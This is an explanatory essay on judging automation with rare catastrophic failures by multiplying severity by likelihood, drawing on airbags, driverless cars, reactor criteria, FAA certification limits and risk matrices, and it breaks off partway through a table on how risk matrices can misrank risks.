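# Severity times likelihood as a test for accepting automation with rare, catastrophic failures

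## What multiplying severity by likelihood means

Some machines, such as car airbags, do a job better than people in almost all conditions and much worse in a few. In a crash, a controller inflates the airbag sooner than any person could react, which protects the occupant in most serious crashes. But if a rear-facing infant seat is in front of the airbag, the inflation can kill the child. An airbag can also inflate without a crash, or fail to inflate in a crash when it should.

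Severity times likelihood is one test for deciding whether to accept a machine that fails rarely but catastrophically, such as an autopilot or a driverless car. The test multiplies how bad each failure would be by how often it happens, adds up the results, and accepts the machine if the total is lower than the harm people do at the same job. Much of the dispute over the test is about what it leaves out. Some critics want stricter limits for worse outcomes, some refuse to include a ruinous loss in an average at all, and some want to know who bears the harm and whether they agreed to it.

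### The sum and what drops out of it

Severity is how much harm a failure does if it happens, measured in a stated unit such as deaths or serious injuries. Likelihood is how often people expect the failure to happen, stated as a rate such as per hour, per mile, per use or per year. The failure region is the small set of operating conditions in which the automation does much worse than the alternative. For example, the failure region of a front passenger airbag includes trips with a rear-facing infant seat in front of it, because the infant would be safer with no airbag there.

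Severity depends on conditions too. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, a framework for building risk models into autonomous robots, works through the airbag that fires for no reason. If a person is driving, the harm comes from the shock of the bag and from the distraction, which can cost the driver control of the car. If the car is driving itself, only the shock remains. So one fault has two severities, and an analyst has to list it twice. Gleirscher also sorts a machine's possible states into safe, risky and unlabelled ones. (The unlabelled states are worth remembering. A failure region drawn on paper covers only the dangerous conditions that somebody has already identified.)

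Expected harm is the sum, over all outcomes, of severity multiplied by likelihood. With L for likelihood, S for severity and a list of n outcomes:

expected harm = (L₁ × S₁) + (L₂ × S₂) + … + (Lₙ × Sₙ)

Severity multiplied by likelihood is often used as a definition of risk itself, according to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers. Beninson and Lindell call the same product the detriment in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*.

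A system that kills one person every ten years has an expected harm of 1/10 × 1 = 0.1 deaths a year. A system that kills 100 people in a single accident every thousand years has an expected harm of 1/1,000 × 100, which is also 0.1 deaths a year. This measure gives no reason to prefer one system to the other.

The systems would be very different to live with, though. Suppose accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, and each system runs for 30 years.

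| | Small-accident system | Large-accident system |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.1 deaths a year | 0.1 deaths a year |
| Chance of at least one fatal accident in 30 years | about 95% | about 3% |
| Chance of losing 100 people in one accident in 30 years | none | about 3% |
| Standard deviation of deaths in a year | about 0.3 | about 3.2 |

The small-accident system will almost certainly kill somebody, and probably about three people. The large-accident system will most likely run for its 30 years without an accident, but it has a small chance of causing a disaster.

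The product of severity and likelihood reflects the long-run total of deaths. If a country ran thousands of systems of either kind for centuries, roughly the same number of people would die, so the product is enough for anyone who cares only about that number. The products for different failures can also be added together, which is very useful in practice. An analyst can combine the risks from a burst pipe, a sensor fault and an operator's mistake into one total and compare it with the total for another design.

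The product of severity and likelihood doesn't show how large any single loss would be or how widely outcomes vary around the average. It also omits who the victims are, whether the 100 deaths fall on one village, and whether the people left can recover. Nor does it show how sure anyone is of the numbers. "Once in a thousand years" might be based on long records from many similar machines or on one engineer's guess, and the product is 0.1 deaths a year either way.

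### Per mile, per year, per fleet

Expected harm takes its units from severity and likelihood. TU Delft explains that engineers often express consequences in money and probability per year, which gives a result in euros per year. If consequences are measured in deaths, the result is in deaths per year. Changing the unit after "per" can make the same failure look negligible or intolerable.

Imagine a driverless car with a fault that shows up once in a million miles. An owner who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter it about once a century, so probably never. A taxi company runs 1,000 of the same cars, each covering 150 miles a day. Its fleet drives 150,000 miles a day, or a little over a million miles a week, so the company encounters the fault about once a week. Both figures are correct because the fault rate per mile is the same, but the owner counts faults in one car and the company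 counts them across its whole fleet.

Neither figure settles whether the fault is acceptable. A passenger choosing a ride needs the rate per mile or per trip. A regulator deciding how many cars to license needs the rate for the whole fleet, which shows how often accidents happen overall. Comparisons with human drivers need the same denominator, and preferably the same kinds of road, because a rate per mile on motorways tells us very little about the rate in a city. The unit of severity needs care too. Adding deaths and broken wrists together requires someone to decide how many broken wrists equal one death, and the total doesn't show what they decided.

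### From fear of thunder to the risk curve

The idea that danger has two factors is at least as old as the *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), a French textbook of reasoning by Arnauld and Nicole, two theologians associated with the abbey of Port-Royal. Its closing chapters deal with probability, and Blaise Pascal may have written them himself, according to the biographical note *Antoine Arnauld*. The last chapter is about a specific mistake, which is to look only at how large a good or a harm is and to ignore how probable it is. A princess hears that a falling ceiling has crushed some people, and from then on she will not enter a house until someone has inspected it. Other people buy lottery tickets because twenty thousand crowns for one crown sounds like a bargain, when they are perhaps thirty thousand times likelier to lose than to win. (On those figures the ticket is worth about two-thirds of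 what it costs.)

Arnauld and Nicole illustrate the correct method with a game. Ten players each put in a crown, and one of them wins the pot. Each player could win nine crowns or lose one, but is nine times as likely to lose as to win. A one-in-ten chance of winning nine crowns balances a nine-in-ten chance of losing one, so the game is fair. They then apply the method to people who are terrified of thunder. Lightning, by their estimate, kills at most one person in two million, so it should frighten people less than almost any other death. They conclude that fear of a harm should be proportional to its probability as well as its magnitude.

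They make an exception for infinite things. A smaller finite thing can always outweigh a larger one if it is frequent or probable enough, which is why the two systems above come out equal. Infinite things cannot be outweighed this way, so in their view the slightest danger of losing one's salvation counts for more than all worldly harms together. The earliest well-known statement of the rule thus already exempts an irreversible loss, and the modern argument over ruin has a similar shape, with extinction or collapse in place of damnation.

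Three centuries later, nuclear engineers needed the rule for a practical purpose. A reactor can fail in many ways, from small leaks to a large release of radioactive material, and a licensing authority has to decide which of them are rare enough to accept. In 1967 the British safety analyst F. R. Farmer proposed a way to do this at a symposium on where to build reactors. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (Griesmeyer and Okrent, 1981) describes his proposal, which had two parts. The first limited expected harm to fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year, or less than one death a year across a hundred reactors. The second was a line on a graph, with an accident's severity on the horizontal axis and its frequency on the vertical axis. Severity was measured as the number of curies of iodine-131 that escape (a curie is a unit of radioactivity, and iodine-131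 is among the most important of the gases and vapours that a damaged reactor gives off). An accident above the line was too frequent for its severity.

Farmer drew his line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where a constant product of frequency and severity makes a straight line with a slope of −1, so a release ten times as large must be ten times as rare. His line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare, and large accidents contributed less expected harm than small ones. This was an early case of a limit that tightens with severity. Griesmeyer and Okrent note that later British papers returned to the plain product by giving the line a slope of −1.

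Farmer's line had two weaknesses that also caused problems for later criteria. It measured severity in curies, so the same limit applied to a reactor beside a city and to one on an empty coast, and someone still had to work out the deaths for each site. It also judged each accident separately, even though ten different accidents just under the line add up to ten times the expected harm of one. Farmer's overall estimate depended on his belief that only a few accidents at any reactor would come near the line.

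By 1981, "risk is probability times consequence" was a common saying. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call it misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap, though the two are plainly different. They propose "probability and consequence" instead. On their account, asking about risk means asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They define risk as the full list of answers, before any multiplication, with each entry a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence. For an airbag, the list would include a bag that fires on the open road, a bag that fails to fire in a crash, and a bag that fires at an infant seat, each with its own likelihood and consequence.

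An analyst can sort the scenarios by severity and plot, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. This plot is the risk curve. The two systems with equal products have quite different curves. The yearly chance of an accident that kills at least one person is about one in ten for the small-accident system and one in a thousand for the large-accident system. For an accident that kills at least ten, the chance falls to zero for the small-accident system and stays at one in a thousand for the large-accident system. The curves cross, so there is no obvious sense in which one risk is larger. Expected harm is the mean of the curve, but Kaplan and Garrick hold that the risk is the whole curve.

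They also say that one curve is not enough either, since nobody knows the true frequencies. They want a family of curves, each with a degree of confidence attached, so that an analyst can say she is 90 percent confident that accidents of a given size are no more frequent than a stated rate. They add an "other" category to the list for every scenario that nobody has thought of, and ask the analyst to give it a probability based on the evidence that nothing of the kind has happened so far. How much such evidence is worth for a very rare catastrophe is a hard question. The nuclear power industry and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in particular have used the triplets, according to the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

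Kaplan and Garrick object to calling the product "the risk", and they show that it loses information, but they do not show that the lost information should change anyone's decision. They grant that an analyst can reduce the curves to one number by giving each level of damage a weight and averaging, though they warn that this discards a great deal. Someone who thinks that a hundred deaths in one accident are exactly as bad as a hundred deaths spread over a hundred accidents can accept their whole paper and still multiply. Changing that person's mind would take an argument that the shape of the curve matters in itself.

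### Three choices

Kaplan and Garrick also think people should judge an option as a whole, with its costs, benefits and risk, instead of asking "what is an acceptable risk?" No sensible person would accept a risk in isolation, and an option that seemed acceptable stops being so once someone finds a way to get the same benefit with less risk.

For automation, there are usually three options: people keep the task, the machine takes over all of it, or the machine does everything except in the failure region, where a person does the job or nobody does it until conditions improve. For driverless cars, the set of permitted conditions is called the operating domain. With the airbag, the options are to rely on belts that people fasten themselves, to fit a bag that is always armed, or to fit one with a switch that turns it off when an infant seat is in front of it.

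Some invented figures show how expected harm ranks the three. Say that human drivers cause 10 serious injuries per 100 million miles in ordinary weather and 20 in dense fog, and that 1 percent of all miles are foggy. A driverless car causes 2 in ordinary weather and 200 in fog, so that in fog it is ten times as dangerous as a person. Weighted by miles, the totals per 100 million miles are:

- people drive everywhere: (0.99 × 10) + (0.01 × 20) = 10.1 serious injuries
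- the machine drives everywhere: (0.99 × 2) + (0.01 × 200) = about 4.0
- the machine drives except in fog, where people do: (0.99 × 2) + (0.01 × 20) = about 2.2

Full automation causes much less expected harm than leaving the task to people, even though half of the machine's harm comes from 1 percent of its miles. The machine could be about 40 times as dangerous as a person in fog before its total expected harm matched that of people. A test based on expected harm can therefore accept a machine that performs very badly in some conditions, as long as those conditions are rare enough.

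A total of 4.0 injuries looks like a clear success compared with 10.1, but it is 1.8 more than the mixed option's 2.2, and those 1.8 look like injuries that somebody chose not to prevent. The 2.2 figure, however, assumes that something or somebody recognises the fog in time, and that a person who has not been driving takes over and drives as well as one who has been driving all along.

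## The case for accepting whatever lowers total harm

Refusing a machine means keeping the alternative, which also causes harm. Suppose human drivers cause 10 serious injuries per million trips and a machine would cause 6. A regulator who refuses the machine chooses four extra injuries per million trips. The victims are hard to notice because no investigator will connect their ordinary accidents with the regulator's decision, but their injuries are just as bad as the ones the machine would have caused.

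The harm from carrying on as before can be very large. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, puts deaths on US roads in 2024 at 39,345, or about 108 a day. Waymo runs driverless taxis and would gain from quicker acceptance. Driverless cars could prevent only some of these deaths, and only gradually, but on this view delaying them needs as much justification as approving them.

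*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a defence of research into how driverless cars ought to behave, says that perhaps the strongest argument against such research is that anything that delays the cars indirectly harms the people who die in the meantime. Its replies include that a lower total may come at one group's expense, and that people may refuse a particularly frightening risk even for a net gain in safety. Both of these reject total harm as the measure. The paper also replies that the benefits are still speculative, which matters even to those who accept that measure, because their estimate of total harm depends on the evidence for those benefits.

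There is an argument from self-interest too. If every passenger makes the same mix of trips, the machine lowers each passenger's chance of a serious injury from 10 in a million to 6 in a million per trip. Before setting out, all of them would choose the machine, including the ones it will go on to injure. (This only works if the mix really is the same. Someone who travels in the machine's worst conditions every day would choose differently.)

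Drivers have lived with this kind of trade-off in airbags for decades. Scanlon and colleagues cite one estimate that airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009, and another that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017. The estimates cover different periods, but the second is more than 150 times the first.

### How bad the failure region can be

Call the share of use that falls in the failure region e, so that the share outside it is 1 − e. Outside the region the machine causes less harm than people do, and the gap between the two rates is its advantage, A. Inside the region it causes more harm, and the gap there is its disadvantage, D. Switching from people to the machine removes (1 − e) × A of harm and adds e × D, so the machine lowers the total when

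(1 − e) × A > e × D

or, after dividing both sides by e × A, when D/A is less than (1 − e)/e. If the region takes up one trip in a thousand, (1 − e)/e is 999. The machine's disadvantage inside the region can then be up to 999 times as large as its advantage outside.

Suppose people cause 10 serious injuries per million trips, whatever the conditions. The machine causes 2 per million in ordinary conditions and 4,000 per million in a failure region that makes up 0.1 percent of trips. In that region it causes one serious injury every 250 trips, which makes it 400 times as dangerous as a person. The table shows where the injuries happen in a million trips, of which 1,000 are in the region.

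| Who does the job | Injuries in ordinary conditions | Injuries in the region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People everywhere | 9.99 | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| Machine everywhere | 2.0 | 4.0 | about 6.0 |
| Machine, with people in the region | 2.0 | 0.01 | about 2.0 |
| The same, if the machine recognises the region 90% of the time | 2.0 | 0.4 | about 2.4 |

The machine causes fewer injuries than people do, 6 per million trips against 10, even though two-thirds of its injuries happen on one trip in a thousand. The break-even point is where the two sides of the formula are equal. The advantage is 10 − 2 = 8, so 0.999 × 8 = 0.001 × D, and D is about 7,990. Adding back the 10 that people cause gives a break-even rate of about 8,000 injuries per million trips in the region, or one in every 125 trips. Below that rate, the machine still has the lower total.

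The share of trips matters as much as the injury rate. If the region is 0.2 percent of trips instead of 0.1 percent, the machine's total rises to (0.998 × 2) + (0.002 × 4,000), or almost exactly 10, and its advantage disappears. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in estimating how often the bad conditions occur can therefore lead an analyst to the wrong verdict.

### Leaving the region to people

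As with the driverless car in fog, leaving the failure region to people reduces total harm, here from about 6.0 to about 2.0 injuries per million trips. If the machine fails to detect the region one time in ten and drives on at its high injury rate there, the total is still only about 2.4, or 3.6 less than under full automation. Expected harm is therefore enough reason to object to full automation here, without a special principle about catastrophes.

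Exclusion also does harm when the detector raises a false alarm. The machine is better than a person on 999 trips out of 1,000, so each false alarm gives an ordinary trip to a worse driver and raises its risk from 2 in a million to 10 in a million. With a detector that catches 90 percent of the region, the mixed system would still do less harm than full automation unless false alarms affected about 45 percent or more of ordinary trips, so even a crude detector is worth having if only injuries count.

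The larger drawbacks are probably expense and inconvenience. Somebody has to pay for the sensors and standby operators, or passengers have to accept journeys that stop when conditions turn bad. A company that runs a million trips a year would weigh these drawbacks against three or four serious injuries a year. Sometimes a handover isn't possible, as with the airbag, so the driver has to set the switch before setting off.

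### Safer than whom?

Engineers and regulators call their version of this argument a positive risk balance, meaning that an automated system must cause less total harm than the humans it replaces. A German government ethics commission adopted the criterion in 2017. The law blog post *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019) quotes the commission's second guideline, under which a licence is unjustifiable unless the system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving".

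This makes lower total harm necessary for a licence but not sufficient, and the same guideline puts the protection of individuals above all other utilitarian considerations. According to the University of York, the commission's report does allow a system to do slightly worse than a person in some cases, as long as the overall balance is positive. Being 400 times worse on one trip in a thousand is far more than "slightly worse", but the sum of harm does not distinguish between them.

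*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how an assessor could calculate expected harm across all the scenarios in a car's operating domain. The assessor would use data from cars on the road to find how often each scenario occurs, and simulations to estimate how likely it is to end in a crash and how severe the injuries would be.

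Choosing what to compare the result with is harder. The German guideline refers simply to human driving. Op den Camp and de Gelder define a positive risk balance against a "state of the art" human-driven vehicle, while the EU rules they cite refer to a competently and carefully driven manual one. The EU also requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria for their own systems, although *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) says that nobody has yet concisely defined what level of risk is unreasonable.

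The average driver is the obvious benchmark for an automated car, but a slightly strange one, because national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) describes a car that crashes at the average rate as, statistically, "somewhere between drunk and sober". Goodall used a study that had recorded more than 3,500 drivers in their own cars over three years. Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving made up about 18.7 percent of the sample but 12.3 percent of the crashes. He calculated that someone who always drove this way would have about 13.5 crashes per million miles, a third fewer than the 20.2 for all drivers.

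Nearly all of that difference comes from attention. Attentive driving has a rate of 13.5 on its own, whereas sober driving only brings the rate down to 20.1. (The study counted low-speed bumps that damage nothing, so the pattern for deaths could be quite different.)

Comparing the machine with careful drivers can change the verdict. If Goodall's ratio held for serious injuries, careful drivers would cause about 6.7 per million trips in the invented example. The machine's 6.0 would be only slightly lower, and the break-even rate in the failure region would fall from about 8,000 to about 4,700. In other cases the choice of comparison matters less. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless taxis and 4.06 for human drivers. The human figure includes distracted, tired and impaired people, as Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis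 crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, but cutting it by a third would still leave about 2.7.

The age of the car matters too. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman objects to comparing a brand new robotaxi, with airbags, stability control and automatic emergency braking, to a human population that includes people in cars more than 20 years old. Some of the robotaxi's advantage would come from being new, and a person could get that part by buying a new car. Scanlon and colleagues nevertheless treat the existing fleet as the main benchmark, and careful drivers and newer cars as secondary ones.

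If the goal is to minimize total harm, automation should be compared with whatever would happen if people refused it, which depends on the decision. For a city where robotaxis replace a cross-section of ordinary trips, the alternative is the existing fleet, including drunk drivers and old cars. For a buyer choosing between two new cars, it is the new car without automation. For a passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus, it is the bus. Koopman points out that a car as safe as human-driven ones is still more dangerous per passenger-mile than mass transit.

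A machine that is safer than the average driver can still increase total harm if the people who switch to it are careful drivers. Suppose it causes 8 injuries per million trips, compared with 10 for the average driver and 6.7 for careful ones. It would make the roads more dangerous each time it replaced a careful driver, though safer when it replaced a drunk one. Goodall also prefers the careful driver as the benchmark, but for a different reason. Laws already forbid drunk driving and speeding, and he thinks it would be irresponsible to introduce a machine that crashes as often as an occasional law-breaker. His reason depends on what the public is entitled to expect from a machine, which total harm alone can't establish.

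Koopman adds that if automation makes travel cheaper, people will travel more, and a rate per mile does not show the resulting harm. In the example, trips could grow by two-thirds before the machine's injuries reached the original total. A car that is only 10 percent safer than human drivers would lose its whole advantage if mileage rose by 11 percent. Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per head of population. The extra trips are presumably worth something to the people who make them, but neither measure includes that value. Koopman accepts a positive risk balance as necessary for acceptable safety but not sufficient, and he and Widen list it, "for comparable conditions", as one criterion among several.

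### The price of waiting

Machines improve, so a regulator who waits may get a much better one. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research organisation, estimates the harm that waiting would cause. It compares allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with holding them back until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

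RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents two of about 500 scenarios that were run. In the first, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than human-driven cars. They are about 90 percent safer by 2035, account for 80 percent of US mileage after 40 years, and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars go on sale in 2040. Buyers adopt them faster, so they reach 80 percent of mileage in 30 years, but they have saved 580,000 lives by 2070.

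Waiting saved no extra lives in the long run under any of the conditions Kalra and Groves explored. At best the two policies came out about equal, and at worst waiting cost more than half a million lives. Early launch also did better in the short run in nearly all conditions, as Canadian Underwriter reported in *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, when the work came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

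These figures were never forecasts. Consumers could not buy such a car by 2020, and driverless cars today mostly belong to commercial fleets. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) explain that the user of their model chooses how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. The figure of 1.1 million lives therefore depends on assumptions, and it is useful to ask which of them affect it most.

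We can roughly reconstruct RAND's estimates by assuming 40,000 road deaths a year without the cars and straight-line growth in both adoption and safety between the dates above. An early launch then saves about 840,000 lives and a late launch about 432,000. Both numbers are lower than RAND's, which include traffic growth, but the ratio between them is nearly the same. If developers could reach 90 percent by 2035 without selling any cars, and launched then, that would close only about a third of the gap. The rest of the gap remains because people take decades to replace their cars, so an early launch gets more people into the safer cars sooner even if developers learn nothing from it.

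The same reasoning can justify accepting a machine that is worse than people. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that cars "not quite as safe as human drivers" might save more lives in the long run if developers used early deployment to improve them rapidly. Suppose such cars drive 5 percent of all miles and are 10 percent more dangerous than people. With a baseline of 40,000 road deaths a year, they would cause 200 extra deaths annually. Cars that drive 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer than people would save 28,800 lives a year, or 2,400 a month. If the early launch made those safer cars available at that scale one month sooner, the lives saved would offset 12 years of the extra deaths.

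These cars would fail a test of positive risk balance, since they do more harm than the drivers they replace, but would pass a test of total harm over 50 years. But the 200 deaths a year would start at once, while the estimate of 28,800 lives saved depends on a forecast of how fast software improves and how willingly people buy it. A developer with a bad product could make the same argument, and it would take decades to show that it was wrong.

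### Whether deployment speeds up improvement

Kalra and Groves had reason to expect early cars to improve quickly. Driving software learns largely from the roads and situations it encounters, so more miles should mean faster progress, and in 2017 developers had only small test fleets with trained drivers at the wheel. Waiting would do about as well as early launch only if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

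The history of the airbag partly supports the claim that deployment helps make a technology safer. Engineers proposed the first designs in the 1950s, and General Motors put airbags on the road in the early 1970s. Some early designs endangered certain occupants, and later changes reduced the risk to people who sat badly or too close. But Scanlon and colleagues find that fundamental improvements to a safety technology tend to slow once it is in use. Airbags are decent evidence that deployment helps engineers find situations in which a technology fails and correct the design, but much weaker evidence that it will take a car from 10 percent better than human drivers to 90 percent better.

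Developers can also learn a good deal before they release a car to the public. Goodall reports that safety drivers in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.7 million miles of testing between September 2014 and November 2018, or roughly one every 23 miles. Each was a chance to find a fault while someone was there to prevent a crash. This testing reveals common faults quickly, but not rare ones. In the worked example, a serious injury in the failure region happens about once in 250,000 trips, so a small test fleet might run for years without one.

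Waymo's record makes "implausible" look too strong. The taxis with 68 percent fewer crashes had covered about 50 million miles without a driver, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places over the same period, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. Waymo came fairly close to the 75 percent improvement that Kalra and Groves used as a strict standard without widespread deployment, since its fleet did only about 0.02 percent of the local driving. But the project began in 2009, so the improvement was not especially rapid, and Kalra and Groves were counting deaths, not crashes. One company's history isn't enough to show whether a bigger fleet would have reached the same level sooner.

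Kalra and Groves recommended a middle ground between 10 percent safer than people and nearly perfect, partly because a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. For a machine with a small failure region, a better compromise may be to launch early but not everywhere. The machine in the worked example is only 40 percent safer than people overall, but it is 80 percent safer in ordinary conditions. If people take over when the machine recognises the failure region, which it does nine times out of ten, the combination is 76 percent safer and would meet a 75 percent standard on the first day.

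The developer gives up experience of the region, since the software learns very little about one trip in a thousand from the 999 ordinary ones. Sending the machine through the region unsupervised to learn about it would cause about 4 serious injuries per 1,000 trips. A developer may be able to get much of the same experience with far fewer injuries by putting a trained driver in the seat, or by using a closed track or simulation.

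## The worse the outcome, the rarer it must be

Aviation regulators use a different test. Before they certify an airliner, its manufacturer has to identify the ways its systems could fail, sort those failures by how bad they would be, and show that each one is rare enough for its class. Each class has a maximum rate, or tolerability limit, that applies whatever the system's benefits. An automatic landing system that prevents a hundred crashes still has to meet the limit for the crashes it could cause.

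This test can reject a machine that lowers total harm. Suppose a new landing system would prevent ten fatal crashes in every billion flight hours and cause five, for a net reduction of five. Under a ceiling of one fatal crash caused per billion hours, regulators would still reject it. If airlines would have flown it for 50 million hours a year, rejecting it would mean one more fatal crash every four years on average.

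Supporters of ceilings expect the manufacturer to respond by improving the system. Suppose two years of redesign reduce the crashes it causes from five per billion hours to one. The delay results in an extra half a crash, but the redesigned system then prevents 0.2 more crashes a year than the first version would, so it makes up for the delay in two and a half years. Someone who cares only about total harm would answer that certifying the first version now and replacing it in two years is better still. So the disagreement is partly about whether manufacturers would pay for the redesign once they had permission to sell.

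### One in a billion

*System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309, 2024) is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on certifying the systems of large aircraft. It sorts failures into five classes by severity and limits how likely they may be in every class except the one for failures that have no effect on safety.

| Class | What the failure does | Highest average rate per flight hour |
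|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduces safety margins or causes some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduces safety margins, possibly with injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Seriously injures or kills a small number of people, or overloads the crew | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

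To get the average rate, an analyst predicts how many times the failure will happen over the lifetimes of all aircraft of that type, then divides by their total flight hours. A failure that happens only in rare weather therefore counts in proportion to how often aircraft meet that weather, just as it does in a calculation of expected harm. The ceiling stops a manufacturer from offsetting failures against benefits, but the rate it limits is still an average over good and bad conditions.

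The figure of one in a billion goes back to a safety standard that British regulators applied to Concorde in the 1960s, while it was still in development. According to the FAA, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total turned out to be impractical. For their later general requirements, the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, such as losing all control of the tail, and gave each an equal share:

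1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit began as a share of an existing accident rate, and it depends on a guess about how many shares there are. If 2,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 100 million hours. Over that time, a single catastrophic condition at the limit would have about a 10 percent chance of occurring. A hundred such conditions would cause about ten crashes, and 500 would cause about fifty. Farmer's line for reactors had the same weakness. The FAA says that its figures are not targets for the accident rate, and it has kept them because the safety of aircraft in service has been acceptable.

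The ceilings are also less strict on large accidents than they appear. A catastrophic failure has to be 100 times rarer than a hazardous one. If the hazardous failure kills one person and the catastrophic failure kills 150, the expected deaths at the two ceilings are 1 and 1.5 per 10 million hours, so the product of severity and likelihood is close to constant. For a failure that kills two people, the rule is much stricter than a constant product would be, because two deaths are enough to make the failure catastrophic. A failure that kills 500 is in the same class and has the same ceiling.

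### No single failure

Designers have to show both that a catastrophic failure is rare enough and that no single failure can cause one. They have to assume that any single component may fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, for instance when a failure is so physically implausible that it will never happen, and it has separate rules for some hazards, such as engine rotor bursts.

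Designers usually have to add a backup to meet this rule. Suppose a flight computer fails once in a million hours, and losing it would be catastrophic. That is 1,000 times more often than the rule allows. With a second, independent computer, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a million multiplied by one in a million, or one in a trillion.

A shared cause, such as a design flaw or a leak that soaks both computers, can make this calculation wrong. If just 1 percent of failures take out both computers, the rate of losing both is one in 100 million hours, which is ten times the ceiling. The FAA therefore treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

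A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. If mechanics check the second computer every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed when the first one does could be up to one in a thousand, so the rate of losing both rises to as much as one in a billion. With a check every 20,000 hours, it could reach one in 50 million. The 2024 revision added a requirement that manufacturers eliminate such hidden failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can last. One acceptable method is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks below 1/1,000.

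The revision also gave the FAA a separate hazardous class, which its European counterpart already had. It called for clearer records of failure modes and pilots' response times, as Congress had instructed in 2020 after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Software fits this scheme badly because it doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions arise, so there may be no meaningful failure rate per hour. The FAA classifies mistakes in requirements, design and implementation as errors, which can cause failures but are not failures themselves. It accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so manufacturers instead follow a planned process for specifying, writing and checking the software, with more rigor when the possible consequences are worse.

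A machine-learning component is even harder to check. A vision system that has learned to mistake an unusual glare for a clear runway has no broken part, and probably no line of code that a reviewer could mark as wrong. Reviewers could still use the severity of a crash to decide how strict the checks should be, but not what they should consist of.

### The risk matrix

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, to decide which hazards need attention. One of the best-known is in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which assigns each combination to one of four risk levels.

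| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Improbable generally means a probability of less than one in a million. Even an improbable catastrophic hazard is rated at least Medium risk unless engineers eliminate it, and training, warnings and protective equipment do not count as elimination.

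These levels are less absolute than the FAA's ceilings. The Department of Defense defines an acceptable risk as one the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. A program can therefore go ahead with a High risk if the right official accepts it and a representative of the system's users agrees. The standard is under review, and DeLuca (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a summary for people in defence procurement, says hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomy must go through the same process.

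A grid this coarse puts very different hazards in the same cell. A fault that could kill one technician and a fault that could kill 500 passengers are both catastrophic, and if both are improbable, both are rated Medium.

Some organisations also number the rows and columns and multiply the numbers, which can underrate rare catastrophes. Suppose each step on a five-point scale means ten times the severity or ten times the likelihood. A rare catastrophe with likelihood 1 and severity 5 then has the same expected harm as a middling hazard with 3 for both, but it scores 5 and the middling hazard scores 9. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a critique of such scores in computer security, shows that two scenarios with the same score can differ in risk by a factor of almost 1,000.

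### When the matrix gets the order wrong

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a simple matrix might call a fault severe if it injures at least ten people and frequent if it happens at least once a year. A fault that is both is rated High, a fault that is neither is rated Low, and the rest are rated Medium.

| Fault | People injured each time | Times a year | Expected injuries a year | Rating |
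|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | Low |
| B | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Medium |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | Medium |

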